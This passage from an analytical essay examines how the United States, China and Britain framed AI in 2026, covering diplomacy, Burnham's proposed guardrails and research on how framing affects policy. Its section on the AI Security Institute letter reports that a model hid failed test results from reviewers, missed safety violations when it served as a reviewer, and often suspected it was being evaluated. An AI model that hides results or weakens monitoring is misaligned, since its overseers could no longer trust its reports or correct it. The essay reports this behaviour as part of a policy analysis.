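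Trump's reasons for the change concerned the sound and accuracy of the term "AI". He had complained about it on social media, and on 4 December he said that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be a little careful with that, which is as close as he came to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presents the change as the start of an era, under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence".

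The name "super intelligence" fits the entity framing, since people normally describe minds, not weapons, as intelligent. But there is little sign so far that the new name has led the government to spend more on controlling the technology. Its approach is still to have more of the technology than China does. Export controls have become tighter, while the voluntary testing scheme of June has gained no new legal force. The White House has also run a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", which suggests that it does not want the public to see the technology as a danger.

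The new name is not needed to explain Bessent's talk of keeping human judgement in command. A defender of the name could answer that ten weeks is a short time and that such talk was new for this administration, but Chinese officials had used similar language about plain "AI" for years, and Vance had worried aloud in 2025 about whether anyone could pause it.

The new name may create a practical problem for people who take the entity framing seriously. They had used "superintelligence" to distinguish a future system that could overpower its makers from a program that sorts email. Hendrycks and colleagues built a strategy on that distinction, and OpenAI's founders wanted an international agency only for systems above that threshold. If an American diplomat now proposes limits on "super intelligence", the official meaning of the term covers all AI. The American testing centre has already changed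 its name for the second time, and the British institute now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### A hotline, a lock, an epidemic or a bargain

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, regards the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. The texts support her, because they contain no promises to build less or allow verification. The measures may still be useful. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that he was sending aircraft to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the aircraft's purpose.

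The AI channel could prevent a similar mistake. If an American company's agent attacked a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing would probably assume that a spy agency had sent it. A quick message saying that no one had ordered the attack might help, but a government that had ordered it would send the same message. Without some way to check how the model came to act, Beijing would have to decide whether to trust Washington. The channel would also fail if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023, when he declined a call from the Pentagon after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

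In September a group of American and Chinese experts asked for nuclear-style safeguards for AI, a more demanding measure. Nuclear safeguards range from locks on individual weapons to inspectors who count fuel. Inspection faces the same problems with chips and copied models as every proposal for an atomic agency for AI. Locks are more promising because a country can fit them to its own systems without trusting anybody. American officials described their weapon locks in public in the early 1960s, partly hoping Moscow would copy them. They gave up little by doing so, because the locks would make a rival's bombs safer without making them more destructive.

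The argument applies to AI only in part. A method of containing a model during tests is much like a lock, and the United States would lose little if a Chinese laboratory used it. But an army needs a model to do reliably what its owner wants before it will trust the model in battle, so a method of achieving this also has military value. Officials who see AI as a tool therefore have a reason to keep good alignment research secret, but giving it away makes sense to those who fear a rival's misaligned system.

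Another proposal is to treat AI risk like a pathogen. The comparison probably appeals because it falls between the tool and entity framings. A virus has no plans and serves no government, but it spreads whatever its country of origin intended, so states can cooperate against it without settling whether it is an agent. Public health also has a threshold for reporting, which the incident channel lacks. Under the International Health Regulations, officials ask whether an outbreak's effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may well spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment. With small changes, the same test would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

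Those rules did not protect South Africa, however, when its scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021. Other countries closed their borders to South Africans within days. A government that reported an escaped model could likewise expect lost sales and gloating from its rival. The analogy with viruses also fails because countries compete to have the most capable model, and much of the danger comes from that competition.

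Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the competition between governments and proposes a plan for pacing AI based on trade. In general, if two governments each gain something valuable for as long as both hold back from racing, restraint becomes worth more, and a government that cheats loses the trade as well as the agreement. They can also exchange these benefits in stages, so neither has to trust the other with everything at the start.

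Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to trade, but the offer loses value as Chinese manufacturing improves. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to license, because China was trying to build its own. The two governments were also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side, but these may be too small an inducement to slow an industry that both governments regard as decisive.

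Linking safety to trade also means that a quarrel over trade or anything else could break the safety arrangement. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Bessent insists that military safeguards have nothing to do with competition. Keeping the two separate protects the safeguards from such quarrels, but it also means that neither side loses anything else by ignoring them. Salib's approach and Lonergan's reading can both be right, since a working channel might be a precondition for a larger bargain, though a channel alone gives no laboratory a reason to slow down.

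### Burnham's line in the sand

On 22 September, the day before Xi's visit began, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global deal on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he offered Britain as an honest broker.

He was far more urgent on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. The broadcaster CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he described AI improving itself without human direction as a dangerous tipping point. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails.

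| Guardrail | Framing | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Entity | Reliable methods of alignment and monitoring |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Either | An agreed definition of an incident |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Either | Access to models, including unreleased ones |
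| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Tool | Controls on users and on the release of models |

"AI does what we want" is the plainest statement of the alignment problem that a head of government has put at the centre of a diplomatic proposal. But Burnham did not say who "we" are, the same ambiguity that troubled Anthropic and the Pentagon. Americans, Chinese and Britons want different things from AI, and so do companies and their customers. The second half of the guardrail, on noticing trouble and stepping in, is easier for rivals to accept because it leaves each free to decide what its own systems are for.

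Burnham also used both framings. His best evidence that the public was in danger was a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had probably enabled. That is misuse by people, and aligning the tools with the attackers' wishes would not have prevented it. The tipping point, by contrast, is a danger from the systems themselves. Most of the practical measures he announced, including a cybersecurity bill and a review of departments' defences, deal with attacks. The Budget added £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing of advanced AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement gave no figure for how much would go to research on control.

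### "No known methods"

The case for the tipping point rests mainly on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham on 29 November and that he asked it to publish. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They added that they had no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

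Their argument has two parts, and the first is that AI is improving quickly. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by almost three and the second by more than five. The newest models were improving faster still. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

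The other part concerns oversight. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When it served as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts, and in 51 percent when it could also see the written reasoning behind the behaviour. Perhaps a plausible explanation makes a violation look acceptable, as it sometimes does to human inspectors. The model suspected it was being examined in 85 percent of runs, so its conduct in those runs may be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Companies hope to use AI to supervise AI because people can't read everything the systems produce, and these results make doing so look less safe.

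De Zoete and Burnikell concluded, while stressing great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's means of overseeing them. A sceptic can fairly object that "no known methods for ensuring" is a hard standard, since nobody can guarantee that a large computer program or a new recruit will always do as intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers can contain a component that nobody fully trusts. The letter does not refute this answer in general, but it weakens it for advanced models, because the institute found that monitoring them is getting harder.

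If the letter is right that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, no company can satisfy the compact's first guardrail today. Governments could treat the guardrail as a condition and hold back any system that fails it, or as an aim and let companies carry on while they look for methods. Burnham's announcement contains no limit on capabilities, which suggests an aim, but his phrase "a line in the sand" suggests a condition. Such a line would also be hard to place. By Anthropic's figures, AI's share of the company's research rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and there was no obvious day on which people stopped being in charge.

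### Objections at home and abroad

Burnham wants an international agreement before a British AI law, although Parliament has pressed for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense, since the leading companies are American and might respond to a strict British law by releasing their models elsewhere first. But it leaves Britain asking others to accept a third guardrail that has no legal force in Britain. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

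The institute has not asked for such power. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, says its staff do not seek to mandate requirements, only to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards. They may have judged that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. Onwurah has raised a related doubt about Britain's independence. In her September letter, she complained that Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took what she calls a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

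The harder problem is abroad. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports Burnham's attempt to lead but says he needs the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The "coalition of the willing" in its headline would be much easier to assemble than a G20-wide compact, but it would be nearly useless against a tipping point if the two countries that build the most capable models stayed out.

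Neither government has a record of accepting outside standards. Kratsios made Washington's reluctance clear at the Security Council in September, and Beijing prefers the United Nations to a plan made in London. Their language has some common ground, since Bessent wants to keep human judgement in command and Chinese officials have repeatedly asked for human control. The institute has promised to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

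## Did the framings change policy? What studies show

In the autumn of 2026 American, Chinese and British leaders all spoke of keeping people in control of AI, but it is unclear how much such language affects what governments do. Researchers have been counting and comparing elite language about AI since about 2020, and have described it fairly well but learned much less about its effects.

### Counting the race

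*Mainframes*, an early study published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 English-language articles for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI as a race between countries or companies. The articles came from Reuters, the trade outlet Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs, and were published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers noted whether people invoked the frame to explain events, to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who used the frame to call for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon.

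The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. That was two years before Putin's remark about ruling the world and China's plan to lead in AI, so the specialist press was writing about a race before those events made it famous.

In a later and much larger count, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 sources. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and only 3,207 used any of the four frames it studied.

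| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 |
| A world without work | 688 | 301 |
| An economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

The competition frame clearly led, but these figures are a poor guide to what strategists thought. The researchers' program matched keywords, such as "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it also counted companies' boasts about outdoing their competitors. Three press-release services supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses (about 30 percent) by the researchers' own count. Their database lacked the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post.

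The phrase "killer robots" comes closest to the entity framing. Its share of AI articles peaked in 2015, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four. Governments still continued the Geneva weapons talks, so the talks did not depend on how often the phrase appeared in the news.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of securitization in a 1998 book. In their account, a political actor declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the actor can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or bypassing normal procedure. The theory applies whether or not the danger is real. It predicts that exceptional measures will follow if the audience accepts that survival is at stake, but not if the audience rejects the claim.

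Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 texts from the US government, technical experts and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes and counted them. They distinguished threat language, which names an enemy and demands urgent action, from risk language, which describes possible harms and proposes rules and safety margins to manage them.

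President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study, about 20 percent of the order's tags concerned regulation and under 2 percent concerned militarization, compared with about 3 and 11 percent for the National Security Commission on AI. They attribute the contrast mainly to the two institutions' mandates. They also considered whether the framing depends on the president, since most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but a 2020 Trump order used risk language and they call the result inconclusive.

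Their measure is flawed because it partly reflects a document's topic rather than its attitude. In one of their texts, a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, 44 percent of the tags concerned militarization, four times the commission's share, even though the service writes neutral briefings for Congress. No one measured how audiences reacted, although the theory depends on their acceptance.

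Biden's order, which stressed risk, also fits the theory awkwardly because it used an emergency power to impose an ordinary rule. It required developers to report on their largest training runs, a requirement that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to routine rules in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A scholar who expects exceptional measures can find them in almost any strong policy, which makes the theory hard to refute.

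Some speakers present AI as a danger to humanity rather than to one nation, which scholars call macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears, who found that such efforts usually fail because great powers put their own security first. The American record since then fits that finding. The toughest compulsory measures, the chip controls and the exclusion of Anthropic from military work, targeted a rival country and a distrusted supplier. Warnings of danger to humanity led mostly to declarations and voluntary tests. A single measure can still serve both national and global security, as when a government makes a laboratory guard its models against Chinese spies, which also keeps them from terrorists.

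### One framing, three sets of rules

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared 31 policy documents from 2015 to 2023, eleven each from China and the United States and nine from the European Union. They expected differences in national outlook and found some, but all three governments described AI as both a military capability and a useful instrument with manageable risks. American documents were a partial exception, because their talk of "human-machine teaming" makes AI sound more like a colleague.

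Schmid and her co-authors attribute the agreement to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A government that calls AI manageable can keep seeing itself as the provider of security. That may be right, but documents alone cannot show how secure anyone felt. The sample is also dated, since only one of the 31 documents, the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons, came out after ChatGPT.

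The EU went on to pass a binding law, China made companies register their chatbots, and the United States relied largely on voluntary testing. Because all three shared the same view of AI, that view cannot explain why their rules differ. It might help explain why none of them capped how capable an AI system may be.

Scholars of strategy often work with similar assumptions. Bode reviews the field in *AI Technologies and International Relations* and finds that some writers in strategic studies treat technology as a neutral instrument, while others treat it as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt. The second view resembles the entity framing, but it places technical progress, rather than a machine, beyond control. It can make restraint look pointless even to someone who thinks every AI system is perfectly obedient. Bode also describes newer work that questions the arms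 race thesis. Her review, like Hatz's review of nuclear analogies, covers scholars and does not measure how many officials share their views.

Ordinary Americans use other comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted 11,790 valid answers into 20 main groups. Tools and brains each made up about 10 percent, search engines 9 percent and assistants 8 percent. No group was about a race between countries, but the question was about how AI works, so it was unlikely to prompt answers about China.

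Human-like comparisons became 34 percent more common over the period, as more people compared AI to a friend or a teacher and fewer compared it to a computer. This differs from the safety researchers' entity framing. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to score each phrase by whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it", so a kindly teacher counts as human-like. Their measure of warmth also rose by 41 percent. The public was coming to see AI as a more agreeable being, while the experts who thought of it as an actor mostly feared that it would not cooperate.

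### How an analogy could reach a policy

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. They include a tool, an agent, an alien, a brain, electricity and a pollutant. He also described five ways an analogy can affect policy. An analogy may influence what engineers build, what researchers study, which problems governments take up, which remedies they consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology.

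His Soviet example comes close to an official tool framing. In the early 1950s an anti-American campaign condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Wiener had founded, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and the prevailing view became that computers are "tools to think with" and not "thinking machines". Research moved towards the management of large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But the campaign left early military computing largely alone because the state wanted the computers, so the framing seems to have mattered most where no powerful customer objected.

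For over a decade, the American armed forces called computer networks a "space", a domain of war like land or sea, and Maas thinks this helped bring about a separate Cyber Command. It may have, although a growing number of attacks on military networks would have been reason enough to create one.

Maas offers these cases as illustrations, not tests, so they can't establish how often any route matters. The legal route is the most convincing, because a definition takes effect whatever anyone believes. The Geneva definition, for example, excludes software that only recommends targets. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison implies different duties.

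### Experiments on metaphor

In the best-known experiment, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus", with the same statistics. Readers of the "beast" version were a little under twenty percentage points more likely to propose police and prisons, while readers of the "virus" version were more likely to propose social reform. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a majority favoured law and order with either version.

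The result has not held up consistently. In four experiments published in 2014, Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the work and added a version with no metaphor. They found that the metaphor had no effect and that people leaned towards enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed since their first study and that the list of possible answers needed updating. With a revised list, they found an effect again. A single metaphor may therefore have a small effect on some people, depending on how the researcher asks the question.

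Framing probably has less effect outside the laboratory, where a minister hears about AI for years from people who disagree. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that when people hear competing frames, a frame's strength matters more than how often it is repeated, and frames of similar strength tend to cancel out.

Wording can affect officials' decisions, however. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported on experiments with more than 400 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changed the politicians' choices, much as in Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment. Calling AI a tool is a different kind of framing, because it suggests a comparison instead of stating the same fact in another way.

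Experiments on AI have mostly tested the public, and few have measured support for a policy:

- Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China in 2018. On average people weakly supported both more spending on military AI and cooperation with China, and many saw no contradiction.
- Markus Langer and colleagues found in 2022 that people judged the same decision-making system differently, including how far they trusted it, depending on whether the text called it an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence.
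- Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain in a study published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or disinformation.
- For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers tested definitions of AI. The two most effective made people likelier to understand that AI detects patterns and less inclined to think of it as sentient.

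Hoes and Gilardi found evidence that talk of extinction does not draw the general public's attention away from present harms, contrary to a common complaint about the Bletchley summit. None of these experiments gave officials the same facts about AI in tool wording and in entity wording and then asked what they would do.

### Accompanying, justifying and causing

Studies of elite language adequately show that framings accompany policies. For example, commissions that describe an AI race also ask for funding to win it. A researcher needs only dated texts and dated decisions to show that the two occur together.

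It is harder to show that officials use a framing to justify what they have already chosen. This requires evidence that the decision came before the description, or that the policy survived a change of description. The American centre that tests AI models is evidence of survival, since it has been renamed twice and still tests models. So is the US-China dialogue, which one capital describes as being about "super intelligence" and the other as being about AI. Schmidt described AI one way to Congress and another way to readers, and seems to have matched the description to the audience. A framing used as justification can still have consequences. If legislators will fund AI safety only when it is called security, the work depends on that word, even though the idea for the work came from elsewhere.

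The strongest claim is that framings cause policies, meaning that officials with the same interests and evidence would have acted differently under another description. Missile defence is a good historical candidate. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recount how a group of scientists came to oppose it in the 1950s and 1960s. The scientists argued that a missile shield, though it sounds harmless, would lead the other side to build more missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, cultivated officials, and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and in 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty restricting such defences. Cost and doubts about whether the systems would work also helped. The new description probably persuaded officials less than the argument behind it, which explained how the harm would come about and what to do.

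### Rival explanations

Industrial interests are the most obvious alternative explanation for policy. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words by politicians, officials, companies, advocates and others in the EU, Britain and the United States. Stone concluded that industry uses the language of journeys and races deliberately, while advocates choose their words less carefully. But a sample of speeches cannot establish intent, and Stone has a stake in the comparison, wanting advocates to do better. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that companies' motives for warning about China include avoiding regulation and profiting from geopolitical conflict.

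Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines people rather than language. Citing reporting by WIRED, it traces key work on the October 2022 chip controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. CSET, the same centre that counted the race language, considers American leadership in AI an important goal. This is good evidence that a small network mattered, but it is at least as consistent with influence by experts and their ideas as with influence by companies. The controls also reduced American chipmakers' sales in China, so companies in the industry did not all want the same thing.

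Changes of government explain only some of the shifts. Washington's turn from "safety" to "opportunity" followed an election. But Britain took "safety" out of its institute's name with no change of government that month, and the Trump administration, which had played down safety in 2025, set up a testing scheme for advanced models in 2026. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment also saw continuity across a change of government, with the Biden administration keeping the view of China that Trump's first administration had adopted.

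Anthropic's Mythos had shown its hacking ability in between, which suggests that demonstrated behaviour was a cause. Stix and Maas describe a similar pattern on a smaller scale, where incidents such as the discovery of a discriminatory algorithm in British visa decisions changed policy. Behaviour alone does not explain policy either. After the break-ins of summer 2026, British MPs wanted new rules and Trump did not, but their interests and framings both differed.

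Several research designs could help to separate these explanations.

| Design | What it could separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trace drafts, emails and interviews to find whether the policy or the wording came first | Causing from justifying | Officials misremember, and files stay closed for decades |
| Compare one government before and after an incident | Model behaviour from a change of government | Lobbying and language may change at the same time |
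| Compare several governments after the same incident | Model behaviour from interests and framing | Governments differ in many other ways |
| Study decisions that cost leading companies money | Industrial interests from the rest | Companies disagree with one another |
| Give officials the same briefing in tool or entity wording, at random | Framing from everything else | An answer in a survey is not a policy |

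Randomly assigning officials to read a briefing that describes AI as a tool or as an entity would be the clearest test of whether the wording affects their views, but it needs more officials than researchers can usually reach. Suppose half of those who read the tool version support a limit on AI capabilities, and the entity version raises this to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, a researcher would need nearly 400 officials in each group. Testing whether news of a misbehaving model changes that effect by ten percentage points would take about four times as many officials in total.

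The September 2026 order that renamed AI is a weak natural experiment because it applied to nearly all federal agencies on the same day. A researcher could compare agencies that adopted "super intelligence" quickly with those that kept writing "AI". But an agency may have adopted the term quickly because its head was close to the White House, which would also affect its policies.
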